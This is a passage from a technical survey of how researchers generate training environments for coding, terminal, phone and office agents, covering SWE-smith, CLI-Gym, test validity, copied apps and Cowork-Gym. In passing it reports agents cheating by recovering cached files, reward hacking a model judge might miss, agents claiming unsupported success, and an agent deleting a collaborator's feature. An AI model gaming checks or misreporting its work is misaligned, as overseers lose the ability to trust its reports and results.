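SWE-bench, a widely used family of coding benchmarks, starts from past bug reports and reconstructs the software as it stood at the time, which usually requires a separate image for each task. *SWE-smith* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2025) sets up the software first and then creates the bugs. An agent installs the current version of a repository, a person checks the installation, and the system then breaks the code in hundreds of ways.

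SWE-smith stores each bug as a small patch on top of a shared image. Its 50,137 tasks come from 128 repositories and take up 295 gigabytes, or about 2.3 gigabytes per repository. SWE-gym, an earlier collection of about 2,400 real bug reports, takes up 6 terabytes, or about 2.5 gigabytes per task. Building SWE-smith cost $1,360 and took about 20 hours of one researcher's time, but that price includes written bug reports for only about 10,000 of the tasks.

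Suppose a shop's code contains this function, which decides whether a refund is allowed:

```python
def can_refund(amount, paid, already_refunded):
    return amount <= paid - already_refunded
```

One of SWE-smith's methods changes an operator at random. If it changes `<=` to `<`, the shop can no longer refund a payment in full. The project already has three tests:

| Test | Expected | Original code | With the bug |
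|---|---|---|---|
| Refund $80 of an $80 payment | Allowed | Pass | Fail |
| Refund $30 of an $80 payment | Allowed | Pass | Pass |
| Refund $100 of an $80 payment | Refused | Pass | Pass |

The system keeps a bug only if it breaks at least one test that used to pass. The first test becomes a "fail-to-pass" test, which the agent's repair must make pass, and the other two are "pass-to-pass" tests, which the repair must not break. A model writes a bug report from the patch, a failing test and the test output. The report might say that full refunds fail while partial ones work. The agent can solve the task by restoring the original operator.

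The agent can see and run these tests, so it may find the fault without much help from the report. This makes the task less like real debugging. When Yang and colleagues gave the teacher a failing test in place of a report, the model trained on the resulting trajectories tried to reproduce the bug in 127 of 500 benchmark problems, compared with 379 for the model trained with written reports.

For the main experiment, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B imitated 5,016 successful trajectories from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Its score on SWE-bench Verified rose from about 7% to 40.2%, compared with 58.2% for the teacher. Yang and colleagues also compared the kinds of bug by training a 7-billion-parameter model on 507 trajectories of each:

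| How the bug arises | Tasks | Candidates that break a test | Trained model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model edits a function to add a bug | 17,887 | 56% | 5.7% |
| Ordinary code alters a function at random | 15,641 | 40% | 8.6% |
| The system merges earlier bugs | 10,092 | 97% | not tested |
| A model rewrites a function from its description | 4,173 | 35% | 8.8% |
| A model undoes a real past change | 2,344 | 34% | 9.2% |

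The last three scores are too close to rank, since each has an uncertainty of nearly two points. But the deliberately written bugs, the largest group, were clearly less useful.

### Breaking the system around the code

A repository's history records how its code changed, so researchers can go back to a version with a bug. Nobody keeps a similar history of broken installations, missing libraries and wrong settings on engineers' machines. *CLI-Gym* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has an agent create these failures. The agent starts in a working container, is told to make certain tests fail, and tries commands until they do. The system saves the damaging commands so it can recreate the broken state, and another model writes the problem description.

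In one example, the agent overwrites 24 bytes near the start of two shared libraries that the data-analysis package pandas needs. Pandas then fails to load, and some basic Linux commands stop working. Editing the project's code can't fix this, so the repairing agent has to work out that the library files are damaged.

Lin and colleagues made 1,655 tasks from 29 repositories, using 2.3 billion tokens. People took much longer to build Terminal-Bench, for which 93 contributors wrote 229 tasks. Only some of those tasks were included in the published benchmarks. Strong models produced 417 successful repairs, of which Lin and colleagues kept 291. They discarded repairs with fewer than 20 steps and those in which the model cheated, for instance by recovering files from cached copies.

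Training on those 291 trajectories raised Qwen3-32B's score on the 80 tasks of Terminal-Bench 1.0 from 10.3% to 32.4%. Training instead on 48,000 trajectories of ordinary code repair raised it only to 22.1%, and training on both raised it to 38.9%. On version 2.0, training on both raised the score from 5.7% to 19.5%.

With the number of trajectories fixed at 100, the score also rose as they came from more repositories. This is a cleaner test of variety than Agent World Model's or ToolSpace's.

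### Starting from written skills

*Terminal-World* (Cheng, Wang et al., 2026) generates tasks from agent skills, which are written instructions that people share to help agents do a particular job. A model can derive the task from the skill's goal, the starting files from the situations in which the skill applies, and advice for a teacher model from the skill's instructions on how to proceed.

The researchers collected 10,000 skills from two public directories, removed irrelevant or thin ones, and kept the 1,000 with the most downloads. They also combined related skills into longer workflows and paired each skill with different imagined users. In a small trial, adding five users per skill increased the number of distinct scenarios in 250 tasks from 74 to 145.

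This produced 5,723 environments, each with a trajectory from DeepSeek-V3.2, at $0.17 apiece. The teacher received the skill's advice, but the researchers removed it before training so that the student would learn to plan without it. Training on these trajectories raised Qwen3-32B's score on Terminal-Bench 2.0 from 4.5% to 31.5%. Nemotron-Terminal-32B, which was trained on about 490,000 examples, scored 27.0%.

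The 8B version's score rose from 2.2% to 15.7%, more than twice that of the 8B model from Endless Terminals. Much of that difference may come from the teacher, as it did with ToolSpace. The tasks are still short, with trajectories averaging about 13 steps.

### When the tests are wrong

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) defines a valid task as one where "every solution that satisfies the instruction passes and every other solution fails." Tests often reject correct solutions or accept incorrect ones. In the refund example, an agent might replace the faulty line with `return amount <= paid`. All three tests would pass because none covers a payment that the shop has already refunded, but the shop could then refund the same $80 twice.

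The opposite mistake is a test that requires something the agent couldn't have known. In one SWE-Gym task, the bug report asks for a warning about an outdated feature but doesn't give its wording, while the hidden test requires the original developers' exact sentence. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a group of eight rollouts that all added the warning. Two used the exact sentence and passed, while four others failed only because their wording differed. GRPO then favours the two that passed, so training rewards guessing the wording.

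Zhang and colleagues had two language models examine 2,001 SWE-Gym tasks to find out how common such tests are. The researchers counted a test as faulty only if it rejected an actual alternative fix that followed the report. By this measure, 55% of the tasks had a faulty test. The models still had to judge whether each alternative was reasonable. Two of the researchers checked 45 of the suspect requirements without seeing the models' verdicts, and both agreed on 33.

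The audit also found that at least 26% of the distinct patches that passed were wrong, because they broke something that had worked before. The true share is probably higher, since this method misses incomplete fixes.

Filtering tasks by pass rate removes the less harmful faulty tests. In a sample of 512 tasks, 74% of those that a 9-billion-parameter model never solved had a faulty test, compared with 20% of those it sometimes solved. The never-solved tasks mostly produce silent groups, so their faulty tests barely affect the model. A pass-rate filter keeps the sometimes-solved tasks, and those with faulty tests produced about a fifth of the groups that did affect the model.

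Zhang and colleagues then trained the model on equal numbers of tasks from each set and averaged three runs:

| Training tasks | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.2% | 53.8% |
| Original | 60.2% | 53.5% |
| Original, without never-solved tasks | 61.3% | 51.4% |
| Audited | 62.6% | 56.2% |
| Audited, with extra tests | 62.6% | 57.3% |

The gains from auditing are modest, and runs on audited and original tasks overlap on each benchmark. But averaged over both benchmarks, every run on audited tasks gained more than every run on the originals. The extra tests caught about a quarter of the wrong patches but did not clearly change the scores. The benchmarks may not show a benefit because wrong patches can also pass their tests.

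Stricter tests introduce errors of their own. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) describes SWE-ABS, a project that strengthened the tests in SWE-bench Verified. The project had to revise or remove new tests in 53 of the 500 tasks because they depended on details of the reference fix. The strengthened tests then rejected 2,184 of 11,041 patches that had passed the original tests.

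Zhang and colleagues studied real bug reports with tests that developers wrote for their own use, so their 55% figure may not apply to generated tasks. SWE-smith's agents can read the tests, which should prevent some requirements from being hidden. Endless Terminals' agents can't read them. Its filter checks that o3 passed each task's tests at least once, but those tests may still reject other good solutions.

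### Hard tasks and impossible ones

Like Agent-World's filter, the o3 filter discards tasks that are too hard along with impossible ones. Gandhi and colleagues acknowledge that their pipeline therefore can't produce tasks beyond o3's ability.

Judging by Zhang and colleagues' 74% figure, keeping all the unsolved tasks would bring back many broken ones. The sound ones are still worth keeping. When the 9B model trained on audited tasks that it had failed in all eight initial attempts, about 8% of its rollouts succeeded.

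When a generator creates a task by planting a fault in working code, a strong model doesn't have to solve the task first to show that it is solvable. The generator records what it changed, and undoing the change makes the tests pass again, which proves that a solution exists even if no current model can find it. The bug report may still leave out information the agent needs.

Terminal-World relies on a model to judge whether its tasks are solvable, and the teacher failed about 60% of them even with the guidance in the skill. Cheng and colleagues trained on both the failed and successful attempts, and the 8B model scored 15.7%. It scored 10.1% when trained on only the 2,300 or so successes, and 12.4% when trained on a subset of the full dataset of the same size. They think the failures cover harder tasks and include useful examples of recovering from errors. Some failures may also be good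 work that a faulty test rejected.

### Planted bugs and real ones

Real faults often come from a misunderstanding that runs through several files, or from a new feature that breaks an old one, while a random operator change affects one line. To imitate real faults better, *SWE-at-Scale* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reversed 13,407 real bug fixes and used them to train a model to turn correct code into faulty code. In a second version, one model describes the bug in words and another writes it into the code.

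Three engineers compared the resulting bugs with real ones from SWE-bench Verified and chose the one they would be more likely to see at work. They chose the second version's bugs 61% of the time. They chose SWE-smith's rewritten functions at most 52% of the time and its deliberate edits much less often, which fits the weaker training results from those edits. Oddly, the engineers preferred some artificial bugs to real ones, so the comparison measures plausibility more than closeness to real development.

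DeepSeek-V4-Flash also fixed a smaller share of the new bugs. It fixed 33% of those from the second version of SWE-at-Scale, compared with 61% to 80% of SWE-smith's two model-written kinds and 92% of SWE-bench Verified's. Chen and colleagues take this as evidence that the new bugs are harder, but they check only that each bug breaks a test, so incomplete bug reports and overly specific tests could account for part of the drop.

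Evidence on whether real bugs train agents better than generated ones is mixed. With 500 trajectories each, Yang and colleagues' model trained on SWE-smith's generated bugs scored 28.2% on SWE-bench Verified, and a model trained on SWE-Gym's real bugs scored 20.6%, though the two used different harnesses. *Immersion in the GitHub Universe* (2026) compared the two collections under the same conditions and found SWE-smith slightly worse, even though it is much larger. This comparison is fairer, but it comes from researchers who were presenting a new collection of real tasks.

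### Longer tasks

By September 2026, most public terminal environments were too easy for leading models. In *Environment Evolution for Terminal Agents*, Fan, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 47,678 of them and kept 127, removing tasks that were too easy as well as broken ones. Each environment they kept had to meet a set of quality standards and have a reference solution that passed its tests. Claude Opus 5 also had to fail at least four of eight attempts and take an average of at least 30 turns.

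Fan and colleagues, at Tencent, added newly generated environments to reach 500 and then made them harder over many generations. They define the difficulty of a solution with L steps as

D = Σ [−log p(situation) − log p(skill | situation)]

where the sum runs over the steps. The first probability describes how common the situation is for this kind of task, and the second how common it is to need that skill there. A task gets harder when it has more steps, or when a step involves a rarer situation or skill. Each generation changes one of these three things. The log-counting task might first require merging logs from two servers, and later correcting for clocks that disagree.

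After each change, the reference solution must still pass and an empty one must fail. With larger edits, the pass rates of three leading models fell to zero within 15 generations, while the average number of turns rose. Training starts with the earliest generation and moves an environment to a later one once the agent succeeds in more than six of eight rollouts.

After 200 steps of reinforcement learning, Qwen3.6-27B gained 14.4 percentage points on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B gained 18.0. These gains are much larger than those from Endless Terminals, but the models were already far stronger before training and had a context of 256,000 tokens instead of 16,000. Unlike Agent-World, this system doesn't base its changes on the learner's failures. Fan and colleagues report that it kept providing useful training for longer than a method that does.

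This is good evidence that training on generated software tasks can still improve capable models when the tasks are long and carefully checked. The agents had four hours per task on Terminal-Bench, so the result doesn't extend to projects that take several days.

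## Rebuilt applications and transfer to real ones

Researchers can copy Linux and public code freely, but they can only imitate a food-delivery app or a bank's website, working from what users can see. Labs reportedly pay up to $300,000 for a good handmade imitation, and models now build them too. Whether practice in an imitation helps an agent use the original depends partly on how the two differ.

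### Appearance, behaviour and data

Suppose an agent learned the refund task in a copy of a shop's app. The real app may look different, with the refund button inside a menu and an advertisement covering half the page. The agent has learned the steps but can't find where to tap. This mismatch in appearance doesn't affect an agent that only calls tools.

The real shop may also follow different rules, which is a mismatch in behaviour. If the copy refunds any order but the real shop refuses refunds after 30 days, the agent has learned to expect a confirmation that won't come. In a mismatch in data, the screens and rules are identical but the records are different. The copy may have one customer called Okafor and the real shop 40, so an agent that always takes the first search result will probably refund the wrong customer.

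*Mage-VL-Cowork* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) notes that many early imitation websites reduced pages to generic templates and left out controls that longer tasks need. Its replicas follow the structure and styling of captured pages, and take most of their records from real sources such as Stack Exchange and OpenStreetMap. The rules of a website are harder to copy because they usually run on the company's servers, so screenshots can't show them.

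### How Terrarium copies an application

Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *TERRARIUM*, copied 275 mini-programs, which are small applications that run inside a larger one such as WeChat. Each copy takes five stages:

1. A language model searches the web for descriptions of the application, instructions and conditions of use. An agent then operates the real application through its screen and records its actions and what appears.
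2. A model turns this evidence into a specification. It lists what the application can do, the steps involved, the records it needs, and the operations an agent will be able to call. Every input to an operation must come from somewhere the agent can reach, such as the user's request or an earlier reply.
3. The system writes a working program from the specification, with its own database and rules, and fills it with records modelled on public data.
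4. A model invents a user and a situation, then writes a request and a rubric that states the required outcome and any forbidden side effects.
5. An agent attempts the task. If the attempt fails because of the task, the rubric or the program, the system repairs the faulty part and tries again.

The evidence always has gaps. A recording of a hotel-booking program may show the cancel button but not the fee for cancelling late. Terrarium fills such gaps with rules typical of that kind of application, and Wu and colleagues state that these rules are invented. The copy can therefore be complete and consistent but still charge the wrong fee.

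A typical copy has 7 capabilities, 10 tables and 14 operations. In 8,867 of the 13,344 tasks, the agent has to carry out a request. The other 4,477 leave out a detail that only the user knows, and the agent passes by asking for it before changing anything.

### What training in the copies achieved

Wu and colleagues trained three Qwen3 models with GRPO, using about 348,000 rollouts for each. A much larger model, Qwen3.5-397B, scored each rollout using the rubric, the transcript, the final answer and the changes to the database. The team then tested the three trained models on τ²-bench and on AppWorld, a simulated collection of everyday apps.

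| Model | τ²-bench, before | τ²-bench, after | AppWorld, before | AppWorld, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 33.5 | 56.8 | 11.6 | 23.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 40.7 | 59.7 | 18.3 | 28.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 49.6 | 62.2 | 17.8 | 28.7 |

These are large gains for models with no teacher to imitate. In the same tests, EnvScaler's 8B model scored 45.7 on τ²-bench, and Agent World Model's scored 37.4, which is below the untrained model's score. Each figure comes from one training run and one evaluation.

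Much of the τ²-bench gain came from learning to ask questions. The 4B model scored 39.6 when trained only on complete requests and 56.8 when incomplete requests were added, an increase that makes up about three-quarters of the total gain. On AppWorld, which has no simulated user to question, training on complete requests alone produced three-quarters of the gain.

Learning to ask for missing details may also make a model worse at ordinary tasks. On BFCL's multi-turn tasks, the 4B model scored 44.9% after training on complete requests alone and 38.3% after training on both complete and incomplete requests. The mixed training improved its score on tasks with a missing detail but lowered it by 12.5 points on ordinary ones.

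Imitation worked badly here, unlike in ToolSpace. Training the 4B model to imitate 7,362 successful trajectories from Qwen3.5-397B lowered its τ²-bench score from 33.5 to 23.7, though it raised its AppWorld score. The trajectories had at most eight turns, so they may have prepared the model poorly for τ²-bench's long conversations.

Wu and colleagues did not test the trained agents in the original mini-programs. Doing so would take more than redirecting them, because the agents learned to call operations that Terrarium had defined, while people use the originals through screens. The results show that practice in one set of simulated applications helps in another set built by different people, but not that the copies are accurate.

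### Comparing copied tools with the real ones

Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) measured accuracy directly in *MCP-Persona*. They built simulated versions of tools that need a personal account, including those of Lark, an office platform with chat and calendars. People first wrote valid calls and ran them on the live service through test accounts. A model then produced faulty calls, with missing fields, impossible numbers or contradictory settings, and the researchers recorded how the service refused them. Another model used these recordings to write a Python program for each tool.

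The test covered all 14 Lark tools and used 50 records of real calls, half successful and half failed. For each record, the researchers rebuilt the data that the real tool had been working with, so that a copy wouldn't fail merely because a user or calendar was missing. They compared the copies with versions that a model had written from the documentation alone:

| | Written from documentation | Written from recorded calls |
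|---|---|---|
| Valid calls accepted | 12 of 25 | 23 of 25 |
| Invalid calls refused | 17 of 25 | 24 of 25 |
| Overall agreement | 58% | 94% |
| Similarity of replies (TF-IDF) | 0.21 | 0.74 |
| Similarity of replies (METEOR) | 0.32 | 0.87 |

The documentation evidently leaves out many of the rules that determine whether a call succeeds. The 94% is imprecise because it comes from only 50 records, fewer than four per tool. Its 95% confidence interval is roughly 84% to 98%. The paper's description of the test doesn't specify whether the 50 records were separate from those used to write the programs.

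TF-IDF and METEOR compare the words in two texts. A high score is good evidence that a copy returns the same kind of message in the same format, including the right error codes, which an agent needs to learn how to react to errors. But the scores give little weight to a single wrong value, such as a refund amount, which may be the detail that matters most. "Refunded $80 to order 4471" and "Refunded $800 to order 4471" differ by only one digit.

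Similar replies also don't show that the copy changed its records correctly. A copied calendar tool could return a correct confirmation but save the meeting on the wrong day, and the agent would find out only when it looked at the calendar again. Comparing the copy's records with the original's after a sequence of calls would catch this. Wang and colleagues built the tools to test agents and did not train any on them, so the experiment tests the copies' fidelity but not whether training on them would transfer to the real tools.

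### PhoneBuddy: copied apps and real phones

PhoneBuddy is the main test of transfer because people judged its agents on real phones. Tang, Lyu and colleagues trained it at Tencent on a mixture of real apps and copies (*Training Open Models for Agentic Phone Use*, 2026). The copies come from a companion project described in *PhoneWorld* (Liu, Lai and colleagues, 2026).

PhoneWorld starts from screenshots and recordings of a real app. A model sorts the screens into about 25 to 30 types, counts how often each appears, and records which screens lead to which. It also records what each action should change. For example, marking a restaurant as a favourite should add it to the user's list. A coding agent builds the most-used screens first, installs the app, tests it and repairs what fails, and a person does the final check. The 34 finished apps keep the user's changes in a database, so ordinary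 code can check most outcomes and a reset restores the starting state.

Liu and colleagues compared four copied apps with 963 recordings of the originals. When screens were weighted by how often they appeared in the recordings, the copies could display 97.7% of them, reach 92.4% by navigation, and provide working functions for 73.0% (51% for the weakest app). Visual similarity averaged 65%. A copy can therefore look nearly complete to someone browsing it even though screens that don't fully work account for more than a quarter of use.

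PhoneBuddy's 4-billion-parameter model was first trained to imitate about 950,000 recorded actions from real apps and copies. Tang and colleagues then trained two versions of it with 50 steps of reinforcement learning each. One trained only in real apps, and the other split its rollouts equally between real apps and copies. In the copies, code checked the result. The real apps keep much of their state on company servers, so in those apps one model wrote a rubric for each task and another judged the visible evidence against it.

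| Training | One app | Several apps | Mini-apps | All 150 real-phone tasks | AndroidWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 34% | 22% | 54% | 36.7% | 60.3% |
| Then real apps | 54% | 20% | 48% | 40.7% | 77.2% |
| Then real apps and copies | 62% | 18% | 56% | 45.3% | 83.2% |

AndroidWorld is a benchmark of mostly simple, open-source apps on an emulated phone. Both versions had the same number of training steps, so practice on the copies replaced half of the practice on real apps instead of adding to it.

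The mixed version did only slightly better on real phones, completing 68 tasks instead of 61. If the two sets of results were independent, the standard error of the difference would be nearly 6 percentage points, which is more than the gain. Scores on AndroidWorld also improved, which makes chance a less likely explanation. The copies may also have helped for a reason unrelated to their realism, because their code-based checks probably gave more reliable scores than the models judging the real apps.

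Performance on tasks that span several apps did not improve. PhoneWorld's tasks mostly stay within one app, so the agent had little practice at carrying information between apps. The mixed version completed only 9 of the 50 multi-app tasks. In one example of success from Tang and colleagues, it copied a leave request from one app and pasted it into a document in another.

Nobody trained a version with reinforcement learning in the copies alone. Even the version that practised only in real apps had first imitated recordings from the copies, so the experiment has no purely real condition either. The closest thing to a test of copies alone is an imitation experiment by Liu and colleagues with a 9-billion-parameter model, in which every trained version received the same number of recorded steps:

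| Recordings used in training | PhoneWorld | AndroidWorld |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.2% | about 46% |
| 36,000 steps from AndroidWorld | 12.5% | 56.9% |
| 26,000 from AndroidWorld, 10,000 from copies | 65.0% | 71.6% |
| 36,000 steps from copies | 73.3% | 46.6% |

Training on the copies alone made the model far better at using copies but did not improve its AndroidWorld score. Yet replacing some of the AndroidWorld recordings with recordings from the copies raised that score by almost 15 points. This may be because the copies teach general skills, such as working through a long series of screens, which the model can apply only once it also knows AndroidWorld's apps. When the mixture included 10,000 steps from copies, drawing those steps from 34 apps instead of 5 raised the AndroidWorld score from 61.2% to 71.6%.

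AndroidWorld is a hard test of transfer for these copies, because the copies imitate Chinese consumer apps and AndroidWorld's apps are mostly in English. Practice in a copied delivery app could still help an agent in the original, even if it doesn't transfer to AndroidWorld.

### MintAct's synthetic phones and desktops

Apple's MintAct models were also trained in imitations, but of whole operating systems instead of particular apps. In *MintAct*, Gao, Tian and colleagues (2026) had coding agents build four basic phone and desktop systems as web pages, which people checked over several rounds. A model extracted common skills from recordings of real phone and computer use, such as filling in a form or managing a shopping cart. For each group of skills, a coding agent adapted one of the basic systems and wrote tasks for it. This produced 3,348 environments and about 16,300 tasks.

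These environments run in a browser without a visible window, so thousands fit on the training cluster. Each Linux desktop that Gao and colleagues used for real practice needed 10 processor cores and 40 gigabytes of memory.

Two versions of an 8-billion-parameter model received the same synthetic training: the original Qwen3-VL and one already trained to imitate recordings from AndroidWorld, OSWorld (a desktop benchmark) and other environments. A third run trained the second version with reinforcement learning directly in AndroidWorld and OSWorld.

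| Model | AndroidWorld | OSWorld | iOSWorld | Synthetic phone | Synthetic desktop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 47.6 | 33.9 | 2.3 | 26.9 | 39.3 |
| Original, then synthetic practice | 60.3 | 38.6 | 18.8 | 45.6 | 67.9 |
| After imitation | 63.8 | 42.6 | 12.8 | 43.1 | 50.0 |
| After imitation, then synthetic practice | 59.8 | 39.4 | 22.3 | 51.9 | 66.4 |
| After imitation, then real practice | 66.7 | 48.3 | 24.8 | 43.8 | 56.4 |

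The original model gained almost 13 points on AndroidWorld without having practised there. This is the clearest evidence in this group of studies that skills learned only on synthetic systems can carry over to real software. Synthetic practice also helped both versions on iOSWorld, an iPhone benchmark for which neither had training data.

But the version that had already learned from the real environments got slightly worse at them. Its synthetic scores rose by 9 and 16 points while its AndroidWorld and OSWorld scores fell by 4 and 3. A developer who looked only at the synthetic tests would have missed the decline. PhoneBuddy's mixed training didn't have this problem, perhaps because half of its rollouts still came from real apps.

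The same model judged whether attempts succeeded in both the synthetic training and the synthetic tests, so any reward hacking it missed in training would also raise the test scores. It judges from the task and the record of the attempt, so it may also miss damage that never appears on screen, such as a deleted contact. The judge's errors can't fully explain the lower real scores, however, because a model also judged the practice in AndroidWorld and OSWorld, and that practice raised the scores on both.

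*InfiniteWeb* (2026) suggests that an agent can learn persistence from software that doesn't copy any particular application. It compared an agent before and after training on generated websites, using desktop tasks that the untrained version always failed and the trained version always completed. In one task, the agent had to switch a code editor's language to Arabic. The untrained version scrolled through part of the list, decided that Arabic wasn't there and stopped after 5 steps. The trained version kept trying for 15 steps and found it, showing a kind of persistence that doesn't depend on an interface's layout.

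### Which mismatches the experiments tested

| Experiment | Appearance | Behaviour | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terrarium | Absent, since the agent calls tools | Not compared with the originals | Not compared with the originals |
| MCP-Persona | Absent, since the test used tool calls | Tested on 50 single calls | Removed by rebuilding the starting records |
| PhoneWorld's comparison of four apps | Measured | Partly measured, as working functions | Not measured |
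| PhoneBuddy and MintAct | Present | Present | Present |

PhoneBuddy and MintAct exposed agents to all three mismatches at once, so their results can't show which one did the most harm. None of the experiments tested the effect of data separately. That would be fairly easy with a copied application, by training one agent on invented records and another on realistic ones while keeping the screens and rules the same.

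None of these experiments trained an agent only in copies of certain applications and then tested it in the originals, which would be a more direct test of transfer. The hardest steps to test in the originals would be logins, purchases and messages, though an agent can practise them in a copy. *Fara-1.5* (2026) describes a web agent that got 60% of its training data from live websites and about 13% from synthetic environments. On the live sites, its developers dropped any attempt in which the agent asked the user for help with a real login, purchase or message.

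## Cowork-Gym: workspaces shared with a simulated user

In the copied apps, little changes unless the agent changes it, but in an office, other people work on the same files. If somebody corrects the source data when a report is half written, the report becomes wrong even though its author made no mistake. Cowork-Gym, which Zou and colleagues published in October 2026, generates full workspaces in which a simulated user makes changes like this.

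### The five parts of an environment

Zou and colleagues write an environment as (g, s₀, I, π_U, V). The last column applies the definition to an invented office task.

| Part | Symbol | What it contains | In a sales-report task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | g | The instruction and the requirements for the finished work | Summarise March sales by region in a spreadsheet and a short memo |
| Starting workspace | s₀ | Input files, settings and the places where the results should go | A table of sales and an empty results folder |
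| Interfaces | I | The tools the agent may use and its permissions | Reading and writing files, running commands |
| User policy | π_U | A private profile, with rules for when the user speaks or edits files | A sales manager who has corrected figures to hand over |
| Verifier | V | Code checks and a model that judges the work | The totals match the table, and the memo draws the right conclusion |

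In a POMDP, the user's behaviour would be part of the transitions. Listing it separately is useful here because a model has to write it and make it consistent with the other four parts.

Cowork-Gym creates tasks in two ways. In the first, the system picks from a list of 17 capabilities and 14 areas of work, along with a difficulty, a kind of user and an output format, and a model writes a task to match. In the second, it starts from existing files, such as company filings, legal documents or code repositories, and looks for work that somebody could do with them. Real files contain connections that a model would be unlikely to invent from a list of labels.

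### The builder, the verifier constructor and the issue detector

Three agents turn each task into a working environment. They run on the same coding software but have different instructions and permissions.

| Role | What it can see | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Builder | The task specification and the files it creates | The workspace, tool settings and simulated user, but not the tests |
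| Verifier constructor | The builder's files and reference answer | Only the tests |
| Issue detector | The whole package, including the private user profile and the tests | Nothing |
| Agent in training | The public instruction, the shared files and the user's messages | The shared files |

The builder creates the workspace, does the task once to get a reference answer, and then restores the starting files. The verifier constructor works in a separate sandbox, with instructions to recompute the important results from the input files instead of trusting the builder's answer. If one agent wrote both the answer and the tests, an arithmetic mistake could end up in both, and an agent with the right answer would fail the tests.

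The issue detector then does the task itself. It also runs the verifier to check that it accepts a correct result and rejects an untouched workspace and results with missing files or wrong values. The detector also looks for answers leaked into the agent's files and for later user messages that add nothing new. It sends faults in the task, workspace or user profile to the builder, and faults in the tests to the verifier constructor. It then reviews the repaired environment from a clean start. If the environment still fails after the allowed number of rounds, the system discards it.

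This check is more thorough than Agent World Model's, which mainly catches crashes. It can still miss a misunderstanding that all three agents share, and a shared misunderstanding is more likely if the same model plays all three roles. Zou and colleagues don't report how many candidates the issue detector rejected or how often people agreed with its decisions.

### When the user replaces the source table

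The simulated user runs outside the agent's sandbox. One private folder holds the user's personality, goals, knowledge and history. Another holds instructions for each turn and the file changes the user may make. After each stretch of the agent's work, the simulated user reads the agent's response and the files it is allowed to see, then decides whether to answer a question, ask for a revision or edit a file.

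In the sales task, the user might correct the source table after seeing the first draft, as with these invented figures:

| Region | First table | Share | Corrected table | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | $40,000 | 40% | $40,000 | 33.3% |
| South | $30,000 | 30% | $30,000 | 25% |
| West | $30,000 | 30% | $50,000 | 41.7% |
| Total | $100,000 | 100% | $120,000 | 100% |

1. The agent reads the first table, calculates the shares in a spreadsheet, and writes a memo that names North as the strongest region.
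2. The simulator reads the draft. It overwrites the table with the corrected version and tells the agent that West's figures had been missing a week.
3. The agent opens the table again, recalculates the total and all three shares, and rewrites the memo, because West is now the strongest region.

The change to West's row altered every share, so an agent that corrects only that row in the spreadsheet leaves the shares for North and South wrong. If it corrects the whole spreadsheet but not the memo, the two documents contradict each other.

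The builder records which files depend on which, so the verifier constructor can add checks for both documents. The verifier calculates the expected values from the user's edited version of the table. It can also use the trajectory to check whether the agent reopened the table before recalculating.

The simulator edits files only after the agent has stopped working, just before sending its next message, whereas real colleagues sometimes edit while the agent works. In *When to Hand Off, When to Work Together* (2026), people changed, copied and reused unfinished pieces of a design on a shared canvas while an agent was still working on it.

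Even the strongest agents struggle with changes in the middle of a task. *SWE-Shift* (Huang, Li et al., 2026) paused coding agents partway through a task, saved everything, and continued twice from the same point, once with a change and once without. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 67% of the unchanged continuations and 25% of the changed ones. Part of the drop arises because a changed task may add requirements, such as preserving a colleague's work. When the change made earlier evidence out of date, none of the 17 systems ever succeeded in both continuations.

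Agents did much better when a user edited the code directly, with Kimi K3 succeeding in both continuations 64% of the time. But ordinary tests can miss damage to other people's work. In one task, an agent deleted a feature that a collaborator had just added, and all 39 original tests still passed.

### Combining two scores

For reinforcement learning, Zou and colleagues combine the score from the code checks, s, with the score from the model judge, c. Both run from 0 to 1, and the weights w_s and w_c set their relative importance:

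R = s^(w_s / (w_s + w_c)) × c^(w_c / (w_s + w_c))

The reward is a weighted geometric mean of the two scores, so it is 0 if either score is 0. With equal weights, it is √(s × c).

Suppose the agent updates the spreadsheet correctly but leaves the old conclusion in the memo, and scores 0.9 from the code and 0.1 from the judge. The reward is the geometric mean, √(0.9 × 0.1) = 0.3, whereas the ordinary average would be 0.5. A second rollout that scores 0.5 on both has the same ordinary average, so GRPO would treat the two as equally good if that average were the reward. With the geometric mean, the second rollout gets the higher reward, 0.5.

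With this formula, raising the lower score also increases the reward more than raising the higher one by the same amount. If the code score is 0.9 and the judge's score is 0.1, raising the judge's score to 0.2 brings the reward to 0.42, while raising the code score to 1.0 brings it only to 0.32. An agent therefore gains little by perfecting the file format while the content is wrong, or by writing a persuasive memo around the wrong numbers.

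The drawback is that a mistake by either part of the verifier can spoil the whole reward. If the judge wrongly gives 0, the reward is 0 even when the code score is perfect. Zou and colleagues acknowledge that they still need larger human audits to measure how often their verifiers wrongly accept or reject work. They also don't report the weights they used.

### Environments generated and environments used

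| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Environments generated | 64,888 |
| Trajectories recorded | 77,729 |
| Trajectories that passed the validity checks | 24,732 (31.8%) |
| Trajectories used for SFT | 17,312 |
| Environments used for reinforcement learning | 2,873 |

Training used at most 20,185 environments, or 31% of the total, so most of the environments contributed nothing directly to the finished models. This upper bound assumes that every SFT trajectory came from a different environment and that reinforcement learning reused none of them. Reinforcement learning, for which a responsive environment matters most, used 4.4% of the total.

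Some of the unused environments may contain sound tasks that were too hard for the agent. A trajectory failed the validity checks if its record was damaged, if the agent didn't complete the task, or if the agent claimed a success that the evidence didn't support. Zou and colleagues don't separate these causes. They also don't compare training on smaller and larger collections, so there's no evidence that 64,888 environments were more useful than 20,000 would have been.

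The last filter cut the set from 24,732 trajectories to 17,312. It measured how surprising each trajectory was to the model that would be trained on them and, among trajectories of similar length, kept the middle 70%. In a separate comparison, the 9B model scored 32.8 on the ClawMark benchmark before training, 32.7 after training on all the valid trajectories, and 40.1 after training on the selected ones. On the ClawEval benchmark, selection made almost no difference to the same model's score.

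### Results on six benchmarks

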